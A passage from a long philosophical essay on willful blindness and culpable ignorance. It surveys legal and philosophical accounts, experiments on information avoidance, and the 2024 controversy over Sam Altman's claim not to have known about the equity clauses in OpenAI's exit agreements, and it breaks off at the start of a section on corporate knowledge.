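They do give one reason for thinking that many willfully blind people are less culpable. In the drug trade, only the courier can realistically stay ignorant, and he plays a small part and earns little. They can barely imagine how an organizer could be ignorant of his own scheme. But a chief executive can stay ignorant of what her company does, because subordinates do the work and decide what to tell her. She may also profit more than anyone from the result, and she can usually stop what is happening. Her large role should therefore count against her if the courier's small role makes him less culpable.

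### Foxes and ostriches

*Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) describes how criminal defense lawyers maintain deniability. A lawyer rarely asks her client whether he did it. She asks what evidence he thinks the police have, keeps her questions narrow, and cuts him off if he seems eager to confess.

Luban, a legal philosopher, distinguishes two kinds of people who avoid knowledge. The fox intends to do wrong and arranges his ignorance in advance to give himself an excuse. The ostrich is morally weak and avoids the facts because they would force him to make a hard choice, and he may not know what he would choose. Luban regards the fox as no better than someone who acts with full knowledge, since the fox was willing to do wrong all along and has added a deception. The ostrich's culpability depends on what he would have done if he had known. His ignorance gives him little excuse if he would have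 gone ahead anyway, but if he would have stopped, he is less culpable than someone who knew and carried on.

In a 2007 chapter, Luban describes Joseph Hutner, the lead partner of a law firm. Two of the firm's clients, Goodman and Weissman, ran a computer leasing company and had spent nearly ten years borrowing against forged leases. Their accountant discovered the fraud and wrote the law firm a detailed warning. When the accountant's lawyer tried to deliver it by hand, Hutner did not want to see it and wanted the accountant to take it back. The lawyer later said he had visions of Hutner running out of the office with his hands over his ears.

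The two clients brought in more than half of the firm's annual billings. Luban has some sympathy for Hutner and suspects that his reaction was instinctive, which would make him more like an ostrich than a fox. But a fox would also have refused the letter. To tell which he was, an observer would need to know what Hutner would have done after reading it, and there may be no fact about that, let alone evidence.

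### Good reasons not to look

A defense lawyer who avoids asking whether her client is guilty has much the same motive as a drug courier who avoids asking what he is carrying, since both want to be able to say they did not know. Yet most people think the lawyer is doing her job. In *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009), Deborah Hellman compares such lawyers with doctors who avoid finding out whether patients are telling the truth about their pain. She argues that both are justified, and that neither an account based on motive, like Husak and Callender's, nor one that treats willful blindness as a form of recklessness can distinguish them from the courier. She proposes instead that contrived ignorance is culpable when the decision to remain ignorant is unjustified.

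Her test explains why many institutions require people not to know things. A journal may hide an author's name from the referees so that they judge only the paper. A lawyer who receives the other side's privileged letter by mistake may have to stop reading it. *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) likewise suggests that people may approve of chosen ignorance when it keeps a decision-maker impartial.

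In these cases someone else usually has the missing information and can act on it. The journal's editor knows who wrote the paper, and the prosecutor will test the client's story in court. The same applies to a chief executive who says she stays out of safety testing to protect the testers' independence. That is a good reason if the testers can stop a release without her. But if she alone can stop it, and she has arranged not to hear from them, nobody who knows about a danger can stop the release.

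Hellman's test does not measure how bad an unjustified decision is, which is a weakness at least when the test is used to defend the equal-culpability thesis. A manager who skips a report because she wants to get home has no adequate justification, but it does not follow that she is as culpable as one who reads it and ignores the danger.

### The duty to find out

Alexander Sarch, another legal philosopher, tries to supply that measure. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), he treats the willful-blindness rule as a legal fiction, in which courts pretend that people knew something they did not, and he thinks the fiction is defensible within limits. Webster, in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, summarizes Sarch's general theory as holding that people are criminally culpable when their actions show insufficient regard for the interests and values that the law protects. In Sarch's view, a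 willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one, other things being equal, if she is culpable enough for breaching a duty to inform herself reasonably.

On this view, the seriousness of the breach matters more than whether she was planning a defense. Someone who is about to release a product to millions of people and ignores a warning she could read in five minutes has breached a serious duty, while someone who buys a second-hand bicycle without asking for a receipt has breached a slight one, if any. Sarch had already argued in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) that the broad thesis many courts adopt covers too many people, and had also rejected the narrower versions offered by Husak, Luban and Hellman.

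A requirement about motive might exclude too many people. Suppose a factory owner avoids learning what his factory puts in the river only because he sleeps better that way. He is so sure he will never be caught that he gives no thought to a defense. He would not meet Husak and Callender's last requirement, yet he seems no better than a neighbor who avoids the same facts on his lawyer's advice.

Sarch's account requires us to say how much inquiry is reasonable, which is difficult. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, observes that a duty to question all of one's beliefs would be poor advice, while a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to help. Duties of inquiry that follow from a person's other duties are more promising. For example, an executive who has promised to test a model for some danger before releasing it needs to find out whether anyone ran the test.

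Sarch also argues, in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, that if courts let willful ignorance substitute for knowledge because it is equally culpable, they are committed to doing the same for any other equally culpable ignorance, including some reckless ignorance. He is particularly concerned about lawyers, accountants and other professionals who have an incentive not to learn of their clients' frauds. The present rule does not reach them if they never make a conscious effort to remain ignorant. He develops the argument in *Iterated Reckless Ignorance as a Substitute for Knowledge*, a chapter of his book. An accountant might notice something odd every quarter, mean to look into it, and let it go each time. After several years, it's hard to see why the law should treat her more leniently than a colleague who decided once not to look.

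Someone who opposes reasoning by analogy in criminal law could accept that reckless and willful ignorance are sometimes equally culpable and still reach the opposite conclusion, that courts should stop treating either as knowledge until a legislature tells them to. Husak and Callender insist that such reasoning has no place in enforcing criminal law, and they open their article with a Nazi law that let courts punish acts resembling existing crimes. Kennedy objected to *Global-Tech* on similar grounds.

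Politicians do not always distinguish willful blindness from recklessness. In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the U.S. Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had improperly obtained Facebook users' data. As Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan recount, Facebook (now Meta) said it had not known, though Zuckerberg admitted that it should have. Senator Richard Blumenthal called this "in effect willful blindness" and then "heedless and reckless". Zuckerberg had conceded negligence at most, which does not imply either of Blumenthal's charges.

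### Two managers and one report

Suppose Vera and Paul are managers at an AI company, and both must approve the launch of its medical assistant. An engineer sends each of them a report with the subject line "Dosage errors, please read first". Both think it very likely that the assistant sometimes recommends dangerous doses. Both file the report unread, approve the launch and tell a hospital that they know of no serious problem.

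Vera would launch the product whatever the results were, and she wants to be able to testify that she never saw the report. Paul cannot face the quarrel with his chief executive that a delay would cause. If the engineer had told him the results, he would have refused to approve the launch.

| Account | Vera | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| The courts' broad thesis | As culpable as if she had known | As culpable as if he had known |
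| Husak and Callender | Willfully ignorant, and perhaps as culpable as if she had known | Reckless, but not willfully ignorant, since he was not trying to keep a defense |
| Luban | A fox, and no better than if she had known | An ostrich, and less culpable because he would have stopped |
| Hellman | Culpably blind | Culpably blind, since dreading a quarrel does not justify the risk to patients |
| Sarch | As culpable as if she had known, if her breach of duty was serious enough | Possibly the same, since he had the same duty and ignored the same warning |

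Vera is blameworthy on every account, but the accounts differ on Paul. Luban's view seems right about Paul's character, because someone who would knowingly hurt patients is morally different from someone who would not. But patients depended on Paul to read the report, and his cowardice put them in as much danger as Vera's scheming did. That is a reason to judge him harshly for not reading it, even if he is not as bad as she is.

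Paul would also have trouble proving that he was an ostrich, because anyone in Vera's position would also say that she would have stopped the launch if she had known. The best evidence would be how each had behaved before. Paul's claim would be believable if he had delayed an earlier product after a bad report. Vera's would not be believable if she had read a similar report last year and launched anyway.

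### Avoiding knowledge in experiments

Psychologists and economists have shown in the laboratory that some people avoid inconvenient knowledge. In an experiment published in 2007 by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, one person chose how much money she and an anonymous stranger would receive. She could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or they could get $5 each. Of the 19 people who saw all these amounts, 14 (74 percent) chose the equal split.

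Another 32 people saw only their own payments, $6 or $5. For half of them the stranger's payments were the same as before, and for the other half they were reversed, so that the $6 option was better for the stranger too. They could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Fourteen of the 32 did not click. Of the 16 who faced the same payments as the first group, only six (38 percent) chose the equal split. So some of the people who took the extra dollar would apparently have chosen the equal split if the experimenters had shown them the stranger's payments.

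These groups were small, but many researchers have since run versions of the game. Vu, in *Combatting Willful Ignorance*, compares the behavior to avoiding facts about global warming or not wanting to know how farm animals live. In 2023 she and her colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled experiments covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. Forty percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided it.

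Those two figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the avoiders were ostriches. If the people who chose to look behaved as they would have when told by the experimenters, the whole 15.6-point fall comes from the 40 percent who did not look. At least about two in five of those avoiders would then have been generous if told. The rest may have been selfish all along. If this is roughly right, the broad equal-culpability thesis is wrong about a good many people, at least on Luban's view, because they would have behaved better had they known.

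The games show that some fairly decent people will use ignorance as an excuse even when they stand to gain only a dollar, but not how common either type is among executives. The players were dividing a few dollars with a stranger, and nobody had given them a duty to find out anything. They decided alone and in a few minutes, with no subordinates to filter the news and no lawyers to advise them. An executive may have millions of dollars at stake and a reasonable fear of being questioned under oath, which could make her either more likely to read reports or more likely to avoid them. An average of 40 percent also can't show whether a particular executive avoided a particular report.

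### How ordinary people judge it

Jurors have to apply the willful-blindness rule, so it matters whether ordinary people accept the equal-culpability thesis. *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing* (Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues, 2023) tested this with stories about chief executives. In one, Taylor must decide whether to sell a profitable fertilizer that might harm wildlife. A new study has found that it does. Depending on the version, the research report Taylor has read gives the study's result, mentions the study without the result, or does not mention the study. When the report leaves out only the result, Taylor either looks up the study or decides not to. In every version, Taylor approves the fertilizer and it kills animals.

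The researchers asked 201 people to rate the executive's responsibility from 0 to 10. The estimates in their statistical model work out to about 9.4 for an executive who knew, 7.9 for one who had decided not to look, and 6.2 for one whose ignorance was accidental. On average, then, people rated willful ignorance slightly closer to knowledge than to accidental ignorance. They also thought the willfully ignorant executive had considered the harm more likely than the accidentally ignorant one had.

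That suspicion might have explained the whole difference, so in a second experiment, with 395 people, the researchers stated how likely the executive thought the harm was. Participants still held the willfully ignorant executive more responsible, although the gap shrank from about 1.7 points to 0.9. They now thought he was more likely to have launched the product even if he had known. In a third experiment the researchers also stated whether he would have done so, and the gap shrank again. Ordinary people therefore seem to ask something like Luban's question. But they tend to assume that a person who avoids the facts would have gone ahead anyway, and the money games suggest this is often false.

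*Why blame the ostrich?* (Kirfel and Hannikainen, 2023) reports two experiments based on *Jewell*, in which a man carries a suitcase for drug traffickers and deliberately does not inspect it. According to a 2025 review by Kirfel and colleagues, participants again blamed the willfully ignorant man less than one who knew and more than one who suspected nothing. They thought he must have had at least a rough idea of what he was involved in. They expected him to steal if he had to divide money with someone else, whereas they expected the unsuspecting man to share equally. The review also describes research in which people assigned less blame when the information would have been hard to get, and held ignorant people less responsible if they had shown that they wanted to know.

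These findings undermine the idea that the thesis is common sense, but they don't settle how culpable anyone really is. Ordinary people could be mistaken, and rating the responsibility of a fictional executive is different from convicting a real one. A result from the second fertilizer experiment should also worry anyone who relies on jurors to apply the law as written. Some participants read that the ignorant executive thought there was a 50 percent chance of harm, and others read that he thought there was a 20 percent chance. The two groups held him about equally responsible, although neither figure looks much like the "high probability" that the law requires.

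## Culpable ignorance: blame for what one should have known

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford began his essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) with a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that was not very well built and has often needed repairs. The owner has begun to doubt that it is seaworthy, which makes him unhappy because an overhaul would be expensive. Before the voyage, he talks himself out of his doubts. He reasons that the ship has come through so many storms that it will surely come home from this trip too, and that Providence will hardly abandon all those families looking for a better life. By the time the ship leaves, he sincerely believes that it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

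If Clifford's shipowner had told the passengers the ship was sound, he would not have been lying. He would also have had a defense to willful blindness under the *Model Penal Code*, since he actually believed there was no danger. Clifford still held him guilty of the deaths, because he had no right to that belief on the evidence before him. He had come to it by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

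If the owner is equally guilty whether or not the ship sinks, he must be guilty of something he did on shore, since nobody drowns if the ship arrives. The puzzle about culpable ignorance is how much of that blame carries over to the deaths when the ship does sink.

### Ten minutes of a training course

Holly Smith gave the puzzle its modern form in her 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance*. She distinguished the benighting act, by which a person leaves herself ignorant, from the unwitting act, the wrong she later does because of that ignorance. The shipowner committed the benighting act when he suppressed his doubts without having the ship inspected, and the unwitting act when he sent it to sea.

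Goodrich (2023), in *In Defense of Moderation*, adapts one of Smith's cases. Anne, a lifeguard, pulls a drowning infant out of a neighborhood pool and performs standard CPR. The infant dies, but would have survived if she had used the procedure designed for infants. Anne has never heard of that procedure because she slipped out of her training for ten minutes to smoke. She left knowing that she might miss something important.

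Nearly everyone would blame Anne for leaving the class. Whether she is also to blame for failing to save the infant is harder, and philosophers have given three answers:

- Her ignorance is no excuse. She is fully to blame for the failed rescue. Goodrich calls this the conservative answer.
- Her ignorance is a partial excuse. She is to blame for the failed rescue, though perhaps less than fully. This is the moderate answer.
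- Her ignorance is a full excuse. She is to blame for leaving the class and for nothing that followed. This is the liberal answer.

The conservative answer seems too harsh because it blames Anne, who was trying to save a life, as much as a lifeguard who knew the infant procedure and deliberately used the wrong one. On the liberal answer, Anne is only as blameworthy as a classmate who stood next to her smoking and never had to rescue anyone. This has some appeal because only luck separates the two, but few people could tell the infant's parents that Anne bears no blame for what she did at the pool. Goodrich prefers the moderate answer and suspects that most people share his intuition.

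Smith nevertheless made a strong argument for the liberal answer. On her account, a person is culpable for an act only if the act is wrong, the person has a reprehensible set of desires and aversions, and those desires and aversions cause the act. Goodrich shows the appeal of this view with the example of Beth, a careful walker who trips on an uneven sidewalk, falls into a puddle and splashes a passerby. Beth can fairly say "I didn't mean to!" because no bad motive produced the splash. No bad motive produced Anne's mistake at the pool either, because everything she did there came from a wish to save the child.

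A moderate might answer that Anne's bad motive in the classroom carries over to the pool because one led to the other. But a liberal can ask why such a distant motive should count when so many other links in the causal chain do not. Goodrich tries to avoid the difficulty by reversing Smith's order of explanation. He proposes that doing wrong makes a person culpable unless she has an excuse, much as striking a match lights it unless the match is damp. Good motives can supply the excuse, but one may look beyond the wrongful act itself to judge whether the excuse is acceptable. Anne's good intentions may therefore excuse her only in part, since they failed because of her own earlier choice.

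These answers lead to different judgments of an executive whose ignorance has done damage. On the liberal answer, an executive who skips a safety report is equally blameworthy whether her ignorance misleads one reporter or harms a thousand patients. On the other two, she is also to blame for the damage.

### The regress argument

All three answers take it for granted that Anne is to blame for leaving the class. That is easy to accept, because she knew she was taking a risk. But people often leave themselves ignorant without noticing that they are doing anything wrong. In articles published in 1997 and 2004, Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen asked what could make those people blameworthy, and reached a startling conclusion. Following the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), their argument runs roughly like this:

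1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it results from a benighting act for which she is to blame.
3. She is to blame for a benighting act only if she consciously believed at the time that it was wrong, all things considered, or was herself to blame for not believing this.
4. The first three premises apply to ignorance of moral truths as well as to ignorance of facts.
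5. A person's chain of benighting acts cannot go back forever.
6. Therefore, a person is to blame for an act only if she did that act, or some earlier act that led to it, while consciously believing that it was wrong.

The second premise rests on the idea that people cannot choose their beliefs at will. A trainee cannot come to know the procedure for infant CPR just by deciding to, but she can decide to stay in her seat during the training. So blame for not knowing has to come from blame for something the person did or failed to do.

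The imaginary AI executive misinformed a reporter about the night runs because she had skipped the March safety report. By the first two premises, she is to blame for her false statement only if she is to blame for skipping the report. Suppose she didn't realize that skipping it was wrong, because she thought of these reports as routine paperwork. By the third premise, she is then to blame for skipping it only if she is to blame for seeing the reports that way. Perhaps she missed a meeting at which the head of safety explained why they mattered. But if she honestly thought the meeting was optional, we have to ask whether she is to blame for that belief too. We may end up tracing it to her time as a young manager, when she saw no harm in missing meetings, and then she is not to blame for anything, including what she told the reporter.

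*Akrasia* is acting against one's own judgment about what one should do. Zimmerman and another defender of the argument, Neil Levy, think that akratic benighting acts are rare. People seldom put a report down while still thinking "I really ought to read this." According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, Rosen's main point is that nobody can reliably tell when akrasia has happened. An akratic person still holds his judgment as he acts against it, but it is far more ordinary for a person to lose confidence in the right judgment when the time comes to act and persuade himself that the easier course is just as reasonable.

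Clifford's shipowner sounds like the ordinary sort. He at first thought he ought to have the ship overhauled, but no longer thought so by the time it sailed. His blame for the deaths would therefore depend on whether, at some moment while he was persuading himself that the ship was safe, he still believed he ought to call in the shipwrights, and he might not have known that himself.

The "knowing wrong" that the argument requires can rest on a belief that falls short of knowledge. Rosen imagines Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman should not have trusted the chemist, so he did not strictly know that the powder was arsenic, but he believed it was, and he is no less a murderer. This makes the conclusion slightly less demanding, but it would still rule out most of the blame that people ordinarily assign for ignorance.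 Most philosophers think the argument is flawed, but they disagree about which premise to reject.

### Blame without a guilty thought

The smallest fix is to drop the word "consciously" from the third premise. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food still has the information somewhere in her mind, and most people would blame her. If only conscious thoughts counted, people could also avoid blame by never thinking about whether what they were doing was wrong.

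Alexander Guerrero would weaken the premise further. He argues that a person can be blameworthy for acting when she realizes that her act may well be wrong, even if she has not concluded that it is. That would cover Anne, who knew that she might miss something important, and an executive who has a slight doubt about a document but signs it without reading it. Neither change to the premise covers someone who had no doubts at all.

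William FitzPatrick judges such a person by what others could reasonably have expected of him. His example is Mr. Potter, a powerful businessman who thinks his ruthless practices are aggressive but permissible. Mr. Potter may never have acted against his own judgment, but he had the intelligence and opportunity to see the matter differently, and failed to because of faults such as arrogance, dismissiveness and incuriosity. FitzPatrick thinks this is enough to make his ignorance culpable.

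Levy objects that a person can reasonably be expected to do only what he could have decided on by reasoning from what he already believed. To Mr. Potter, the criticisms he hears seem irrelevant and his arrogance does not seem like a fault, so he has no reason of his own to reconsider. But on this view, a man arrogant enough to dismiss every warning would have a better excuse than one who sometimes listens, which is a problem for the objection.

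FitzPatrick's account still requires a vice to explain the ignorance, but some lapses do not seem to come from one. George Sher gives the example of Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in her van on a very hot day while she collects her children from school. The pick-up has never taken long, but this time she spends hours sorting out a case of misbehavior and unfair punishment. She forgets the dog and returns to find it unconscious. She bore the dog no ill will, had no reason to set an alarm, and was not careless when she left the van. Sher still thinks she is blameworthy. In his view, responsibility does not always require awareness, and it can be enough that a person should have known better and could have.

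Critics reply that noticing and remembering are not actions a person can choose to perform, so it is unclear how Alessandra could have done better. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people blame her mainly because of what happened to the dog, and wrongly read a lack of concern into her forgetfulness. But Samuel Murray and colleagues found in 2019 that people's judgments in such cases depended mostly on whether the person had a fair opportunity to remember, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

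Executives are rarely in Alessandra's position. They usually have specific duties, such as reading a report, asking for a briefing or checking a document before signing it, and they can choose to do these things. A critic who can point to such a duty can rely on FitzPatrick's view and does not need Sher's more controversial one.

### Ignorance of facts and ignorance of morals

Elizabeth Harman, Talbert and others reject much more of the regress argument. They think a person is blameworthy when her act expresses a lack of proper concern for other people. A slaveholder in the ancient world who beat a slave showed contempt for him, whether or not she had ever questioned slavery. Harman and Talbert would blame her even if her society had made it almost impossible for her to think slavery was wrong.

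Rosen rejects this because he considers it unfair to blame anyone who, through no fault of her own, sees no compelling moral reason to act differently. That is why the fourth premise of the regress argument treats moral and factual ignorance alike. Talbert answers that it is not unfair for a victim to resent someone who deliberately hurt him. FitzPatrick partly sides with Rosen, because he thinks people deserve blame only if someone could reasonably have expected better of them.

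Harman and Talbert hold that, in general, factual ignorance can excuse but moral ignorance does not. For example, a pilot might start her take-off without realizing that she has not released the gust lock, which holds the plane's controls still on the ground. On their view, she does not show contempt for her passengers, because she does not know that she is endangering them. Criminal law is somewhat similar, since a mistake of fact is a defense to many charges but ignorance of the law seldom is. Douglas Husak has written a book arguing that ignorance of the law should excuse more often.

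The line is not perfectly sharp, even among philosophers who stress concern for others. Angela Smith points out that people tend to remember what they care about, so forgetting a friend's birthday can show how little the friend matters to them. If an executive spends years without learning how his company treats people who leave it, that might likewise show how little those people matter to him.

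This asymmetry makes "I did not know" a more useful defence than "I did not think it was wrong". Suppose one chief executive knows that his company threatens departing staff and regards this as normal business, while another does not know that his company does the same. Harman and Talbert would not excuse the first. They, Rosen and FitzPatrick could all excuse the second, depending on how his ignorance came about.

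### Harm that nobody could foresee

Most of these accounts trace blame back to an earlier lapse, which is a problem when the person could not have foreseen the resulting harm. Manuel Vargas illustrated this in 2005 with a character he called Jeff the Jerk. As a teenager, Jeff deliberately makes himself more of a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular. Years later, as a middle manager, he has to lay people off and does it rudely, without realizing how badly he is behaving. He seems blameworthy for how he treats them, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen that trying to be popular would lead to this.

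John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that it was enough that Jeff could have foreseen, in general terms, that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. Similarly, Anne could easily have foreseen that someone might suffer if she missed part of her training, even though she could not have imagined that particular infant in that particular pool.

But the description cannot be too general, or everything is foreseeable. Anyone who skips a meeting can foresee that something might go wrong. A sensible middle course is to ask whether the neglected duty was supposed to prevent that kind of harm. Lifeguard training is supposed to prevent deaths caused by not knowing the right technique, and the infant's death was one of these. But suppose an executive skips a briefing about the company's electricity costs, and the speaker happens to mention a flaw in one of the company's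 models. If the executive later makes a false statement about that model, her absence partly explains her ignorance, but it is hard to see why it should make her blameworthy for that ignorance.

### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI's chief executive claimed this kind of ignorance in public in May 2024. On May 17, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticizing it, or even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, she wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

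The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in a post on X, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity and said it should never have been there. He took responsibility, said he was embarrassed, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He also said his team had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for its lasting so long.

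On May 22, Vox published documents that made these apologies harder to accept. One was a separation letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days in order to keep any vested equity. Kwon had signed it, along with Diane Yoon, then a vice president. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement not to criticize the company. Altman's own signature was on the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles employees' equity, dated April 10, 2023. Under those documents:

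- a former employee who did not sign a release within 60 days would lose her vested equity
- the company could, at its own discretion, reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed
- the company could decide who took part in its tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff could turn their equity into cash

Piper wrote that the signature page held three signatures, all of them Altman's.

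Vox also described how the company used these powers. OpenAI gave some departing employees seven days to sign. When one asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing could affect the employee's equity. After another refused to sign and hired a lawyer, the company told him he could not sell his equity in future tender offers unless he signed. If OpenAI had carried out that threat, Altman could still truthfully have said that it had not taken back anyone's equity.

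OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether the signed documents contradicted Altman's statement, or directly explain how the clauses could have got into them without his knowledge. Kwon apologized for the distress. A spokesperson told Gizmodo (*How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*) that the company had never taken away vested equity and never would, that it was removing the ban on criticism from its exit papers, and that it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on May 23 the company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their promises not to criticize it, except where both sides had made that promise.

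### Was it a lie?

Altman was lying if, when he posted, he believed that he had known about the threat to equity. His signature is evidence for this, because the documents he signed were about employees' equity, so a clause canceling that equity was not an obscure detail in a contract about something else. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he knew.

But concluding from the signature that Altman lied requires assuming that he read the clauses or had them explained to him, and that he remembered them 13 months later. Chief executives sign many papers prepared by lawyers and do not read all of them. The exit letters stated the threat to employees directly, but the signatures Vox reported on those letters were his colleagues'.

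It is also unclear whether Altman's "this" referred to the existence of the provision or to staff using it to make people sign. If he knew about the provision but not the pressure, his sentence would be true in the second sense, yet most readers would have wrongly believed that he did not know the provision existed. It would then be misleading without being a lie, like Mary's answer about her ex-boyfriend's illness.

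### Was it willful blindness?

To be willfully blind under the two-part test in *Global-Tech*, Altman would have had to believe it highly probable that the exit papers threatened people's equity, and to have taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The public evidence supports neither. No one has produced a warning that reached him before the spring of 2024, or an instruction to keep exit papers away from him. Signing a document unread is not enough to meet the test, because people do it to save time far more often than to avoid learning what it says.

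If the team had found the provision by about mid-April, a month before the Vox story, someone at OpenAI knew about it while the old papers were still in use. Altman did not say in his post when he himself found out. If someone had told him in April that there was a problem with the exit papers, and he had chosen not to hear the details, his ignorance after that would look very different from his ignorance in 2023. Nothing in the published record shows that this happened.

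### Was it culpable ignorance?

Culpable ignorance best fits Altman's own words. He said that he did not know and should have known, much as Mark Zuckerberg did over Cambridge Analytica. This does not prove that he didn't know, since someone who had known would also have had a reason to confess to the smaller fault. If the admission is true, the remaining question is what he would be to blame for.

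The most likely benighting act is that he signed the documents in April 2023 without finding out what they would do to employees. The unwitting wrong would be leading a company that went on threatening the people who left it. Foreseeability poses little difficulty here, because a chief executive can easily foresee that a document about employees' equity might contain something unfair to them, and preventing this is one reason to read it or ask for a summary.

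By the regress argument, even that is not enough to blame Altman unless he thought, when he signed or earlier, that he was doing wrong, and outsiders cannot know whether he did. Guerrero could blame him if he merely had a doubt and signed anyway. FitzPatrick would ask what people could reasonably expect of someone in his position. They could expect a good deal, because he had lawyers who could have summarized the clauses on a page, and OpenAI presented itself as a company that deserved unusual trust. FitzPatrick would also need to find a fault such as incuriosity behind the omission. For Harman and Talbert, not knowing about the threats would tend to excuse him, unless his ignorance showed how little he cared about departing employees, much as forgetting someone's birthday can show a lack of care.

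On Holly Smith's liberal answer, he would be to blame for the careless signature but not for the pressure on departing staff. The moderate answer seems better here. Employees had to decide within days whether to risk millions of dollars, under powers the company held because he had signed for them. Someone who signs for such powers, even without asking what they are, has some responsibility for how others use them.

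Altman's ignorance might still have been less culpable than his "i should have" implied, or not culpable at all. If he had asked the lawyers whether the documents contained anything employees would object to, and they had told him no, he would have taken reasonable care and made an honest mistake.

### What would settle it

The same signature fits all of these accounts, so further evidence would have to show what reached Altman and when.

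| If investigators found | It would support |
|---|---|
| A memo or meeting before April 10, 2023, in which someone explained the clauses to Altman | A lie, if he still remembered it in May 2024 |
| A complaint from a departing employee that he had read and answered | A lie, and stronger evidence than the signature, because it would show that he knew about the pressure as well as the clause |
| A warning that the exit papers were a problem, followed by a request not to send him the details | Willful blindness |
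| Papers sent to him for signature with no summary, and no sign that he asked for one | Culpable ignorance |
| A summary from the lawyers that left out the clauses | An honest mistake, or one for which the lawyers were more to blame than he was |

No evidence of this kind has become public since 2024. The most direct accusation came in April 2025, when 12 former OpenAI employees asked a judge for permission to submit arguments in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that one of them, Todor Markov, said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the agreements and how involved he was. OpenAI did not comment directly on the filing's allegations about Altman.

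Markov was an employee at the time of the dispute. According to Futurism, Altman denied at an all-hands meeting that he had known about the clause, and Vox published the signed documents immediately afterward. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) describes a meeting on May 22, the day the documents appeared, at which Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements. If Altman repeated his denial to employees, it is harder to dismiss as one badly worded post, though this does not show that the denial was false.

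The Decoder quotes Markov as writing that "this course of events" had led him to believe that Altman lied. He inferred this from the denial and the signatures, as any reader of Vox could, and in the published excerpts he does not claim to have seen Altman read or discuss the clauses. Markov had gone to work for Anthropic, a competitor, which might make a reader cautious, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

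Musk's case went to trial in 2026. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman, under cross-examination, rejected testimony from four former colleagues that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. Fortune reported on May 18 that the jury had ruled against Musk. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not establish what Altman knew about the exit papers. OpenAI could probably find out from its own files, starting with whatever its lawyers sent him before April 10, 2023. But such correspondence is normally privileged, and outsiders may never see it unless the company releases it.

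## What a company knows, and California's case against OpenAI

Altman's claim about the exit papers was about his own state of mind, so investigators could in principle check it against the information that had reached him. But much of what AI companies tell the public has no single author. Engineers supply the facts, a press officer drafts the statement, lawyers edit it and an executive approves it, so the statement can be false even if none of them lied.

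Suppose the imaginary AI company puts "We test our models only under constant supervision" on its website. The press officer who wrote it checked with the head of testing, who sent her the written policy. The policy requires a supervisor for every run, and he believes the staff follow it. The engineer who leaves the night runs unattended has never seen the website and assumes somebody approved an exception. An accountant knows only that the company stopped paying night supervisors in March. Each of these people is honest, though some may have been careless.

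In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss a stranger possibility, in which a group reaches a conclusion that most of its members reject. Imagine three managers who must decide whether the company can say that its tests are both sealed off from the internet and watched:

| | Sealed off? | Watched? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
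| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one, and the press office announces that the tests are sealed off and watched. Yet two of the three managers believe the announcement is false. The press officer reported the votes honestly. Ben and Carla are more open to criticism, at least if they see the announcement and let it stand.

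Since a company has no mind of its own to examine, courts need rules about whose knowledge counts as the company's.

### One guilty employee

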